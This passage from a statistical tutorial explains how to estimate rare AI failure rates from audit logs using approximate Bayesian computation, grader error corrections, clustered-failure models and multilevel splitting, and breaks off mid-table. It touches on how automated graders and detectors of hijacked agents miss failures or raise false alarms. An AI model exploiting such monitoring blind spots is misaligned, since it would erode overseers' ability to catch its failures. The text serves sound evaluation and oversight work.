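An auditor who records no failures in 10,000 runs and sets ε to 5 treats the log as if it might have missed up to five failures. Under this assumption, an empty log is equally likely whether the runs contained no failures or five, and impossible if they contained six.

Real omissions don't follow this pattern. If a grader (the person, program or model that labels each run) misses each failure independently, an empty log becomes less likely with every additional failure. The table compares the two assumptions, ignoring false alarms for now.

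| Real failures in the audit | Tolerance of five | Grader that catches half | Grader that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |

*Chance of an empty log, relative to an audit with no real failures.*

With a uniform prior, no failures in the log after n runs, and a grader that catches a share s of failures, the posterior mean failure rate is about 1/(s·n). For 10,000 runs, this is 1.1 per 10,000 if the grader catches 90% of failures and 2.0 if it catches half. A tolerance of five (ε = 5) gives 3.5, the same mean as a grader that catches two failures in seven. An auditor who has such a grader could defend that estimate, but choosing ε = 5 to save computing time makes the same assumption without evidence.

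### Replacing the tolerance with a formula

The fossil model also shows how to avoid a tolerance. Only the tree is intractable. Once the simulator has produced the species numbers N_i, the probability of the real fossil counts is a product of binomial terms. Wilkinson therefore proposes simulating only the hidden tree and accepting it with probability

Π C(N_i, D_i) · α^(D_i) · (1 − α)^(N_i − D_i), multiplied over all epochs.

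The algorithm doesn't simulate fossils, so it doesn't need a distance or a tolerance. The accepted draws follow the exact posterior given the fossil counts.

The difficulty is that these probabilities are tiny. If 100 species lived in an epoch and each had a 30% chance of leaving a known fossil, even the most likely count, 30, has a probability of only about 9%. The product of fourteen such probabilities is around 10⁻¹⁵. Dividing by the largest possible value would help, but Wilkinson notes that this value is hard to find when α is unknown. In practice, he suggests putting back some measurement error, this time with a deliberately chosen shape.

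The analyst can reduce the waste in two other ways. One is to keep every simulated tree and weight it by its probability, which removes the need for a scaling constant, though a few trees may then carry nearly all the weight. The other is to use exact formulas for part of the problem, as Wilkinson and colleagues did in 2011. Given a tree, the discovery probability for each epoch has a known posterior, Beta(1 + D_i, 1 + N_i − D_i), so they drew it directly and used ABC only for the tree and its parameters.

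The same idea works for AI audits. Suppose an audit recorded two failures in 10,000 runs. The auditor simulates a hidden failure rate r and accepts it with probability proportional to

r² · (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹⁸.

This is largest at r = 1 in 5,000, so the auditor divides by its value there. The auditor then accepts a rate of 1 in 10,000 with probability 68% and a rate of 1 in 1,000 with probability 0.8%. Under a log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁸ to 1, this method accepts about 10% of draws and gives the same posterior as simulating whole audits and matching the count exactly, which accepts 2.7%.

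This is only a demonstration when there is a single failure rate, but the method becomes useful when the hidden part is complicated. A simulator might generate a separate failure rate r_i for each session i, depending on the customer, the task and the state of the tools. If session i had k_i failures in n_i runs, the auditor accepts a simulated set of rates with probability proportional to the product of r_i^(k_i) · (1 − r_i)^(n_i − k_i) over all sessions. The auditor doesn't need a formula for how the rates arose.

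This works only if the outcomes are independent given the hidden quantities. When runs share files, the simulator also has to track their state and make each run's failure probability depend on it. With many sessions, the acceptance probability can shrink as it did for the fossils.

### Using a grader's measured errors

In most audits nobody knows the true number of failures, only how many runs a grader flagged. Two numbers describe the grader's mistakes. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of good runs that it flags. The probability that it flags a random run is

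q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a million runs contain about 10 failures. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 flags about 9 of them, along with about 100 good runs. About 92% of its flags are false, and an auditor who treated every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 11.

False alarms matter more than missed failures here. A sensitivity of 0.9 lowers the estimate by 10%, but false alarms can inflate it without limit as failures get rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label samples of content every day. If 0.1% of views violate a policy and the labeller has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of its positive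 labels are wrong. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms.

If the auditor knows s and f, solving the equation for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect screening tests:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for language models that grade other models, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval based on human-labelled examples. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted boundaries, applies the correction because its grader flags too much. It limits the corrected violation rate to between 0 and 1, because the rate can otherwise fall below zero if the grader happens to raise fewer flags than its false-alarm rate predicts.

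The Bayesian version avoids negative rates. The auditor draws p, s and f from their priors, calculates q, and accepts with probability proportional to q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k), where k is the number of flags. This is Wilkinson's method with the grader's measured errors in place of a tolerance. The errors now depend on the true count, because a grader can miss only failures that happened, but Wilkinson allows any distribution linking the simulated output to the data. The priors for s and f should come from a test of the grader on labelled runs.

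### How well the auditor must know the false-alarm rate

The correction subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size, so a small mistake in f causes a large mistake in p. In the example, the grader flags 1.09 runs in 10,000, and 1.00 of those are false. If the auditor took f to be 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the failure rate estimated from the same flags would be more than six times too high.

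Dobi and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. For rare events, uncertainty in f accounts for most of that variance unless many people check many good items. The calculation gives these results for this grader.

| Good runs used to measure f | False alarms expected | Standard error of p from f alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 11 times p |
| 1 million | 100 | 1.1 times p |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.11 times p |

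Collecting more runs from the deployed system measures the flag rate more precisely, but it doesn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from f. Reducing it to about 10% of p requires labelling more than 100 million good runs, whereas 10 million correctly labelled runs would be enough to measure p directly with a 10% error. So a grader this inaccurate saves no labelling if the auditor relies on the correction alone.

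The same problem affects pass-or-fail decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate, equal to f + (s − f) × the original limit. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 and this grader, the auditor would have to show that the flag rate is below 1.09 per 10,000, when a system that never fails would have a flag rate of 1.00 per 10,000.

Checking the flags by hand takes much less work. A million runs produce about 109 flags, of which a careful reviewer would confirm about 9. Dividing 9 by 0.9 and by a million gives the right failure rate, with a relative error of about a third, without requiring the auditor to know f. The auditor still needs to know the grader's sensitivity, s, and checking a random sample of unflagged runs reveals almost nothing about it, because only about one in a million is a missed failure. The auditor could plant artificial failures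 to measure s, but the grader might catch those more easily than natural ones.

### Recent measurements of graders

*APort Vault* (2026) gives some of the clearest figures because it doesn't depend on human labels. It tests AI agents that make payments, and a program checks their recorded actions for unauthorized transfers. The researchers compared two language-model graders with the program's findings across 222,400 evaluations. Grok 4.6 caught 99.1% of the unauthorized transfers and raised 3 false alarms. Mistral Medium 3.5 caught 64.4% and raised 139.

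These counts imply false-alarm rates of roughly 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 1,500. Grok's result is excellent, but if real failures occurred once in 100,000 runs, more than half of its flags would still be false. Grok's three false alarms are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 340,000 to 1 in 24,000.

Other graders do much worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for invented citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4% of those GPT-5.1 flags are actually invented, which implies that it is only about twice as likely to flag an invented citation as a real one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports a similar problem with 21 automated graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. As real failures became rare, false alarms outnumbered them even at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

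A false-alarm rate can also change with the mix of good runs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often detectors were right when they reported that an attacker had taken over an AI agent. With attacks in 2% of runs, 11.7% of one detector's alerts were correct when the other runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct when the other runs were harmless but hard to tell from attacks. Its false-alarm rate was therefore more than three times as high on the difficult runs. An auditor who measures f on easy examples will subtract too little and overestimate the failure rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation examples with the same sampling method as the data they want to correct.

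The reference labels can be wrong too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in source documents and tested whether graders flagged answers that repeated them. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the grader had correctly found a different error, in 2 the reference label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs reference labels that are wrong less often than that, and a clear definition of which errors count.

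Graders can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a subset of those conversations, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. These defects were common, so the study doesn't measure performance on rare failures, but it shows how a check can miss so many. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the check used none of these notes because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An auditor therefore has to measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, not just the grading model.

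The grader was also better at spotting problems within a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than problems that developed over several turns, such as a wrong shopping cart. A single value of s doesn't describe a grader like this, which may miss all failures of the same kind.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction breaks down when a check flags nothing. If the sensitivity could be close to zero, an empty log is consistent with any failure rate. ABC would accept draws with a high p and a very low s as readily as draws with a low p, so the posterior for p would stay close to the prior. More unflagged runs would then add almost no information, and the auditor would have to find out whether the grader can detect the failure at all.

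## Ten failures in an agent audit: what each summary statistic hides

Even with a perfect grader, an auditor can throw away most of the evidence by summarising it badly. Suppose an auditor runs a coding agent 10 times on each of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real use, and 10 of the runs fail. The failures could come from ten prompts that fail once each, or from a single prompt that fails all ten times. The total is the same in both cases, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 1,000 either way.

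The precision is very different, though. The auditor drew prompts at random, so each prompt counts as one observation, whose value is the share of its runs that failed. In the scattered version, ten prompts have the value 0.1 and the rest have 0. The standard error of the average is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, the same as for 10,000 independent runs. In the concentrated version, one prompt has the value 1 and the rest have 0, and the standard error is about 10⁻³, as large as the estimate itself. The nine extra failures on that prompt give almost no information about how many other such prompts exist.

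This only matters if the auditor wants to generalise beyond these 1,000 prompts. The concentrated version gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on the prompts themselves, because it appears that one prompt always fails and the others never do.

### The beta-binomial model

The standard model for clustered failures gives each prompt its own failure rate and draws those rates from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The probability of k failures in 10 runs on one prompt is then

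Pr(k) = C(10, k) · B(a + k, b + 10 − k) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. Two combinations of a and b are easier to interpret. The overall failure rate is p = a/(a + b). The clustering parameter, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), is the correlation between two runs on the same prompt. At ρ = 0 all prompts share one rate, and at ρ = 1 each prompt either always fails or never does. With 10 runs per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1 + 9ρ, so by up to ten.

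The likelihood of the whole audit is the product of 1,000 of these probabilities. A computer can evaluate it in a fraction of a second, so an auditor who believes this model has no reason to use ABC.

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use an even simpler calculation for black-box language models. They give each prompt a separate beta prior, run the prompt several times and update its prior on the results. This suits their case studies, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, but separate priors can badly distort the estimate when failures are rare. With a uniform prior on every prompt's failure rate, a prompt with no failures in 10 runs has a posterior mean of 1 in 12. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the estimated failure rate is 8.4%, or 84 times the observed share. The beta-binomial model avoids this by using all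 the prompts together to estimate how low their rates usually are.

ABC is worth using when the auditor accounts for something the formula doesn't cover, such as shared state between runs, unrecorded selection of logs, or long interactions with hidden steps.

Not every kind of selection causes trouble. Longjohn and colleagues also choose which prompt to run next on the basis of the results so far. The probability of the full record is then a product of two kinds of factor:

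Pr(choice of prompt | earlier results) · Pr(outcome | prompt, unknown parameters).

When selection depends only on recorded outcomes, its probability doesn't contain the unknown parameters, so it cancels from the posterior. Such selection can still badly distort the raw share of failures.

The stopping rule doesn't automatically drop out of ABC. Suppose the auditor runs the agent until the tenth failure and the simulator follows the same rule. Every simulated audit then ends with ten failures, so ABC on the number of failures accepts every draw and returns the prior. The auditor has to include the number of runs as a summary statistic, because it contains the information about the failure rate.

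### What three sets of summaries can identify

To see what each summary contributes, suppose the auditor runs ABC on the beta-binomial model anyway. The prior for p is log-uniform, and clustering is equally likely to be weak (ρ = 0.05) or strong (ρ = 0.5). A prompt that fails at least once in ten runs fails 1.2 times on average under weak clustering and 3.4 times under strong clustering. The auditor sets the tolerance to zero for every summary. The table gives the resulting probability of strong clustering for the two versions above and two intermediate ones.

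| Where the ten failures fell | Total only | Total and number of failing prompts | Both, plus largest count on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts, once each | 55% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One prompt, ten times | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Five prompts, twice each | 55% | 80% | 73% |
| One prompt six times, four prompts once | 55% | 80% | 88% |

The total alone barely changes the prior of 50%, and it gives the same answer for all four audits. Adding the number of failing prompts fully determines the counts in the two extreme cases, because ten failures on ten prompts, or on one, can be distributed in only one way. Adding the largest count changes the answer only in the cases between, and only slightly, because the beta-binomial model has two parameters and the first two summaries already constrain them fairly well.

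The largest number of failures on any one prompt would matter more in a simulator with a separate group of broken prompts. If one prompt fails six times and four fail once, the broken prompts may fail about 60% of the time. If five prompts fail twice each, that suggests a rate closer to 20%. But each added summary makes matches rarer, so the auditor should know which parameter it would help estimate.

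The choice of summaries also changes the estimated failure rate. With the total alone, the posterior mean is about 1 in 1,100 for every audit in the table. Adding the number of failing prompts raises the mean to 1 in 820 for the scattered audit, with a 90% interval from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 520. For the concentrated audit, the mean falls to 1 in 2,900, with an interval from 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 980.

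The estimate falls below the observed rate of 1 failure in 1,000 runs because of how the model treats bad prompts. Under the model, about 1 prompt in 1,000 is bad and a typical bad prompt fails 34% of the time, so this one was worse than most. The 34% comes from the assumed ρ of 0.5. If strong clustering meant ρ = 0.9, the estimate would be 1 in 1,300. One failing prompt can't show whether other failing prompts resemble it, so here the auditor's assumption changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

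Some parameters cannot be estimated from any summary. Suppose all prompts start with the same failure rate, but each failure leaves debris that makes the next run on that prompt more likely to fail. If the chance of failure after k failures in j runs is (a + k)/(a + b + j), every possible sequence of passes and failures has the same probability as under the beta-binomial model. This is a classic result about *Pólya's urn*, in which drawing a ball of one colour adds another of that colour. If the simulator includes a parameter for how much of the clustering comes from debris, its posterior will be the same as its prior, even if ABC matches the complete record. The auditor has to change the experiment, for example by resetting the repository before each run.

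The same thing happens in an ABC application to tuberculosis. *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Fearnhead and Prangle, 2010) reanalyses 473 bacterial samples from San Francisco, grouped by genotype. Of these, 282 had a genotype that no other sample shared, and the largest cluster had 30 members. The model has rates for transmission, for recovery or death, and for mutation. The data contain no dates, so doubling all three rates leaves the likelihood unchanged. The cluster sizes give information about the ratios between the rates, but the posterior for the mutation rate is identical to its prior.

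### A total that can't choose between models

A summary can be sufficient for estimating a model's parameter and still be inadequate for choosing between models. Suppose an auditor records five failures in five sessions and wants to know whether all sessions are equally risky. Under a Poisson model, every session has the same expected number of failures. Under a geometric model, the expected number varies between sessions with an exponential distribution. The total number of failures is sufficient for the unknown parameter within either model.

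Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, showed that such a total can nevertheless be useless for choosing between the models. The usual measure of evidence is the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under the other, with each averaged over that model's prior. If a summary is sufficient within both models, then

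Bayes factor from all the data = g₁/g₂ × Bayes factor from the summary,

where g₁ and g₂ are the probabilities of the detailed record under each model once the summary is known. ABC never sees g₁/g₂. Reducing the tolerance to zero makes the second factor exact but does nothing about the first.

For five failures in five sessions, the missing factor takes only some counting. The Poisson model assigns each failure to a session at random, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely assignments. Only one puts all five failures in the last session, and 120 put one in each. The geometric model makes every possible list of counts equally likely, and there are 126 such lists. So the missing factor is

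- (1/3,125) / (1/126) = 126/3,125, or about 0.04, for the record (0, 0, 0, 0, 5);
- (120/3,125) / (1/126), or about 4.84, for the record (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

The evidence the two records provide differs by a factor of 120, but ABC based on the total cannot distinguish them. The results below use the priors from Robert and colleagues and even odds on the two models.

| Failures in each session | Exact probability of the Poisson model | ABC on the total, zero tolerance |
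|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 6% | 60% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 88% | 60% |

More sessions don't help. If sessions average one failure each, the Bayes factor from the total settles at 4/e, or about 1.47, whichever model is true. The Poisson model therefore has a probability of 60% after five sessions and still 60% after five million.

In this example, adding the product of the factorials of the counts as a second summary would recover the lost information. Robert and colleagues point out that no such fix exists for most simulators, where even the summaries for a single model are insufficient. To measure the effect in population genetics, they compared ABC with likelihood-based estimates on 100 simulated data sets. In a simple problem with 24 summaries, the two methods almost always chose the same history. With 15 summaries they disagreed in 12% of cases, and in a more complex problem they disagreed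 in 26%. With much more genetic data, however, ABC chose the correct history every time. The risk of error is greatest when data are scarce, as in an audit with ten failures.

### When model choice does work

The same group later worked out which summaries are safe, in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (Marin, Pillai and colleagues, 2011). They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the answer depends on the summary's long-run average. If the wrong model can't reproduce that average with any choice of its parameters, the Bayes factor eventually picks the right model. If it can, the Bayes factor is unreliable, because it either favours whichever model has fewer effective parameters, regardless of which is true, or never settles on either.

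Their example compares a normal distribution with the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, both with variance 1. The sample mean, median and variance have the same long-run values under both, and ABC based on all three could not tell the models apart. ABC using only the median distance from the median separated them almost perfectly as the data grew. An auditor can apply the same test by simulating from both models and checking whether the averages of the summaries can be made to agree.

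The total number of failures does not pass this test on its own, because both the Poisson and the geometric model can produce any average. It passes when combined with the number of sessions that had at least one failure. If sessions average one failure each, about 63% of them have at least one under the Poisson model and 50% under the geometric model, and no choice of parameters makes the two models agree on both summaries.

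For rare failures, though, passing the test doesn't help much. At one failure per 1,000 sessions, the models differ mainly in how many sessions fail more than once, which is about 0.5 per million under the Poisson model and 1 per million under the geometric one. An auditor would need tens of millions of sessions to detect the difference. The theorem guarantees the right answer given enough sessions, but that can be more than any audit will have.

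Marin, Pudlo and colleagues (2015) accept in *Likelihood-free Model Choice* that even a valid set of summaries may approximate the exact probabilities poorly in practice. They recommend combining many candidate summaries with a random forest, a machine-learning classifier. They also note that the exact posterior probabilities of the models would be ideal summaries if anyone could calculate them.

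### Posterior means as summaries

The method of Fearnhead and Prangle applies a similar idea to estimating parameters. They prove that the best summary, in the sense of giving the smallest expected squared error, is the posterior mean of the parameter. The posterior mean is unknown, of course, since otherwise nobody would need ABC, but simulation can approximate it:

1. Run a rough ABC analysis to find the plausible range of parameters. This step is optional.
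2. Draw parameters from that range and simulate a data set for each.
3. Fit a regression that predicts each parameter from many features of the simulated data.
4. Run ABC again, using the regression's predictions as the summaries.

The regression reduces hundreds of candidate features to one summary per parameter, which keeps the acceptance probability from becoming too small. In the tuberculosis study, an earlier analysis used two summaries, the number of clusters and a measure of diversity. Fearnhead and Prangle's regression also used the number of clusters of each small size, the sizes of the three largest clusters and several other features. The posterior variances of the two identifiable parameters fell by more than 40%, and on 50 simulated data sets the squared errors fell by 20% to 25%. Using the regression's predictions directly as estimates, without the final ABC run, was much less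 accurate and more than tripled the squared error for one parameter.

In *Learning Summary Statistic for Approximate Bayesian Computation via Deep Neural Network* (2015), Jiang, Wu and colleagues replace the linear regression with a neural network that reads the raw data. They also prove more rigorously why posterior means work as summary statistics. Among all data sets with a posterior mean of s, the average true parameter is s. So if ABC accepts only data sets whose posterior means are within ε of the real data's posterior mean, the average accepted parameter is also within ε of it.

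That guarantee covers only the mean, and for rare failures ε has to be small compared with p. A guarantee of being within 0.001 is useless if the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The regression has the same problem, because squared error in p depends mostly on simulated systems that fail often. A regression can have a low average error across the prior and still fail to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Predicting log p instead makes a tenfold error count equally at every rate.

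A regression can also fit poorly when the data are mostly zeros. Fearnhead and Prangle found this with their regression in an ecological example with 50 population counts per data set. They discarded simulations with 45 or more zeros, which was safe because no observed data set had more than 31. An auditor can't do this, because the data from a real audit of a reliable system are nearly all zeros.

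A summary built for one quantity can also be bad for another. Sisson and Fan (2012), commenting on the method in *Discussion on Fearnhead P. and D. Prangle (2012)*, warn that quantities the regression doesn't target may be estimated less precisely than with the original features. Their example is extreme-value statistics, where researchers want many high quantiles at once. Giving each quantile its own summary makes the list of summaries long and the ABC approximation poor. Running a separate analysis for each quantile takes more computing, and the results may contradict each other.

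Suppose the auditor in the ten-failure example wants to know what share of prompts make the agent fail more than half the time, perhaps because users who send such prompts can't get their work done by retrying. Under the earlier prior, ABC on the total puts this share at about 1 in 3,000 for every version of the audit. Adding the number of failing prompts as a summary statistic changes the estimate to 1 in 4,200 for the concentrated audit and about 1 in 3 million for the scattered one. The scattered audit nevertheless has the higher estimated failure rate, so the two targets rank the audits in opposite order. A regression trained to predict p won't necessarily preserve the difference in shares.

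The auditor can fix this by making the tail quantity the regression's target. To estimate the probability that p exceeds a safety limit, the auditor labels each simulated system 1 if its p exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, then fits the regression to those labels. The posterior mean of the label is that probability. Few simulated systems may lie near the limit, so the auditor should draw extra ones there and reweight them.

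### How much information a summary loses

Recent work gives this loss a number. Bansal, Poudel and Scott (2026), in *Intrinsic Information Rates of Summaries in Simulation-Based Inference*, measure how far the posterior based on the summary lies from the posterior based on all the data. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they average it over the data sets that the prior and simulator produce. They show that this average equals

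I(θ; Y) − I(θ; S),

the information that the full data Y carry about the parameters θ, minus the information that the summary S carries.

In the five-session example, we want to know which model is true. Information is measured here in nats, and learning which of two equally likely models is true provides 0.69 nats. Using the total instead of the full record loses 0.67 nats for (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) and 0.19 nats for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

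Bansal and colleagues also prove that a summary has to carry more information as the data grow, even when a sufficient statistic with a fixed number of components exists. In standard models, the summary needs about one more bit per parameter each time the sample size quadruples, because the posterior becomes half as wide and the summary has to be twice as precise. A dashboard that rounds failure rates to the nearest 0.1% may lose little information after 1,000 runs but nearly everything of interest after a million.

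Their other main result is that adding hidden random noise usually works better than sorting the data into fixed groups when a summary can carry only limited information. They checked this on eight pass-or-fail runs, which have nine possible counts, by trying all 21,147 ways of grouping the counts. Random summaries reduced the loss by up to 0.036 nats more than the best groupings or mixtures of them. An auditor who can keep the exact count gains nothing from adding noise.

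In *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) avoid searching for good summaries by averaging random wave-shaped functions over the data. They prove that, under certain conditions, 2d + 1 such averages are enough to find d parameters as the record grows. For the beta-binomial model, which has two parameters, that means five random summaries. They use neural networks instead of ABC rejection, but the summaries would work with either.

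Those five random summaries can detect clustering only if each function is applied to all ten runs on a prompt together. A function applied to one run at a time can take only two values, one for a pass and one for a failure. Its average is then determined by the total number of failures, so five such summaries contain no more information than that one count. The theorem's conditions rule out using single runs, because the distribution of each function's input must identify the parameters.

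### Checking coverage on simulated audits

An auditor who can't calculate the information loss can still test the whole procedure. The auditor draws a failure rate from the prior, simulates an audit with that rate, runs ABC on the result and records whether the 90% credible interval contains that rate. Over many repetitions, the share of intervals that contain the drawn rate, called the *coverage*, should be about 90%.

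The check is worthwhile because approximate methods often produce intervals that are too narrow. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, shows this for methods that use machine learning. He argues that such intervals do more harm than ones that are too wide, because they can lead scientists to reject a correct theory. An auditor could likewise rule out a dangerous failure rate that is the true one.

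However, good coverage doesn't show that the summaries are useful. Fearnhead and Prangle point out that the prior always passes a coverage check. An auditor who ignores the data and always reports the middle 90% of the prior will be right 90% of the time, on average over the prior. So the auditor should also check how much narrower the intervals are than the middle 90% of the prior.

Averaging coverage over the prior can hide a worse problem, as the earlier audit of 10,000 independent runs shows. With a log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁸ to 1 and a tolerance of two failures, the 90% intervals contain the true rate about 92% of the time on average, but only 53% of the time for a system that fails once in 3,500 runs. Almost all the intervals that miss this rate are too low. Whenever such a system shows two failures or fewer, the procedure accepts simulated audits with no failures, and these shift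 the whole interval below the true rate. Matching the count exactly raises the coverage at this rate to 92%.

The average hides this because only about 1 draw in 30 from the prior falls in the worst-affected range, with failure rates between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 2,000. The tolerance does little harm in most of the other draws. Systems that fail once in a million runs nearly always produce an audit with no failures and a wide interval that contains their true rate. Systems with high failure rates produce so many failures that a tolerance of two makes no difference.

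Even exact Bayesian inference can have this problem. With a uniform prior and zero tolerance, coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 90%, but the interval never contains a failure rate below about 1 in 195,000, because its lower end is above that even after an audit that finds no failures. In these cases the interval overestimates the failure rate, which is at least the cautious direction.

If an auditor combines many ABC analyses that each use the same tolerance, their small errors accumulate in one direction, and Fearnhead and Prangle show that the result can converge on a wrong value. They propose *noisy ABC*, which adds random noise of the same size as the tolerance to the real summary before comparing it with the simulated ones. This restores correct coverage on average over the prior but makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. They recommend noisy ABC for combining data sets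 and ordinary ABC for analysing a single one.

For a single audit, it is better to check coverage at fixed failure rates than at rates drawn from the prior. The auditor simulates, say, 1,000 audits at the safety limit, 1,000 at three times the limit and 1,000 at a third of it, then reports the coverage for each and how many of the intervals that missed the true rate were too low. A thousand audits are enough to estimate a coverage of 90% to within about two percentage points. The auditor should also repeat the test at several levels of clustering, because a procedure that works when ten prompts fail once each may not work when one prompt fails ten times.

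## Matching a detailed behaviour profile: multilevel splitting inside the rejection algorithm

A longer list of summaries can carry more information, but it makes matches rarer even when the simulator's parameters are exactly right. An example is the audit in which ten prompts out of 1,000 failed once each. If runs are independent, about 12% of audits simulated at the correct failure rate of 1 in 1,000 have ten failures on ten different prompts. If the simulated failures must also fall on the same ten prompts as the real ones, the chance drops to about 1 in 2 × 10²⁴.

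That extra detail doesn't help, because the auditor drew the prompts at random and the simulator treats them all alike. But other details do matter. Suppose the 10,000 runs cover ten types of task and the agent failed three times on each. If the simulator links the types through shared parameters, the auditor needs all ten counts. When the expected number of failures on each type is three, the simulator produces exactly three on a given type only 22.4% of the time, so the chance of reproducing all ten counts is 0.224¹⁰, or about 1 in 3 million.

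*Multilevel splitting* can make such matches computationally feasible. It breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones by working through a series of nested events, which here are closer and closer matches.

### Two different rare events

An AI system can fail rarely even when simulated audits often match the real one closely, and the reverse is also possible. In the audit of 10,000 runs with no failures, 47% of simulated audits matched under the log-uniform prior. If a system instead fails on half of its runs, and the auditor makes 1,000 runs on each of ten task types, the chance that a simulated audit matches all ten counts is at best about 1 in 10¹⁶.

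Multilevel splitting reduces the computation needed to match a detailed behaviour profile, but it adds no failures to the real data, so accepting a million draws instead of a thousand doesn't narrow the posterior.

Engineers sometimes face both events in one problem. *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (Friedli, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability that a quantity such as soil contamination exceeds a critical level, given some measurements. Few parameter values fit the measurements, and few of those may put the quantity above the level. An auditor who wants the posterior probability that p exceeds a safety limit has the same difficulty. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a thousand accepted draws will probably include none above the limit.

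Friedli and colleagues note that splitting can start from a posterior sample, which most methods for this kind of problem struggle to do. The auditor could therefore run a second series of levels, starting from the accepted draws and moving towards higher failure rates. The result would still depend on the prior and the simulator as much as the first run did.

### ABC-SubSim, level by level

In 2001 the engineers S. K. Au and J. L. Beck introduced *subset simulation*, a form of splitting, to estimate how often structures fail. Chiachio, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation*, adapted it to ABC by putting a close match in the place of the structural failure. Their algorithm, ABC-SubSim, keeps a fixed share of the samples at each level. DiazDelaO, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian updating and model class selection with Subset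 Simulation*, give 10% as a prudent share for engineering problems. With that share and 1,000 samples per level, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 parameter settings from the prior, simulate an audit with each and record its distance from the real audit.
2. Set the first tolerance so that the closest 100 simulated audits fall within it.
3. Start a *Markov chain* from each of those 100, a sequence in which each sample is a random change to the one before. At each step, propose slightly different parameters and simulate a new audit. Move there only if the audit is within the tolerance and the parameters pass a test that keeps the samples in proportion to the prior. Otherwise, count the current sample again. Nine steps per chain bring the total back to 1,000.
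4. Set a smaller tolerance that admits the closest 100 of these, and repeat until the tolerance is small enough.

Each level divides the acceptance probability by ten, so six levels reach 10⁻⁶. The initial draw takes 1,000 simulations and each level takes another 900, for a total of 6,400. Plain rejection would need about a billion simulations to accept 1,000 draws.

Chiachio and colleagues first tested ABC-SubSim on a series of 100 numbers, each the sum of a new random shock and fractions of the two previous shocks. They estimated the two fractions from 3,000 simulations. *Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* had used a million simulations for plain rejection on the same kind of problem, but the ABC-SubSim samples followed the exact posterior more closely.

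The reduction in simulations is smaller than those totals suggest, because the two analyses kept different shares of their simulations. ABC-SubSim went through three levels, each keeping 20%, which corresponds to an acceptance probability of 0.8%. Plain rejection would need about 125,000 simulations to accept 1,000 draws at that rate, about 40 times as many as ABC-SubSim.

Multiplying the shares kept at each level also estimates the overall acceptance probability. The researchers compared these estimates with plain rejection, using 200,000 simulations for each tolerance. At the four tolerances in the time-series problem, splitting gave 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016, and plain rejection gave 0.207, 0.041, 0.0078 and 0.0017. The estimates agree well, but the smallest probability is about 1 in 600, far larger than one in a million.

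### The price: correlated samples and stuck chains

Neighbouring samples in a Markov chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. The variance of their average is 1 + γ times what it would be for independent samples, where γ measures this correlation. Chiachio and colleagues measured γ on a longer series of 1,000 numbers, for three choices of the share of samples kept. The last column measures the computation needed as the number of levels times 1 + γ.

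| Share kept per level | Levels needed | γ | Independent draws worth 1,000 samples | Relative cost |
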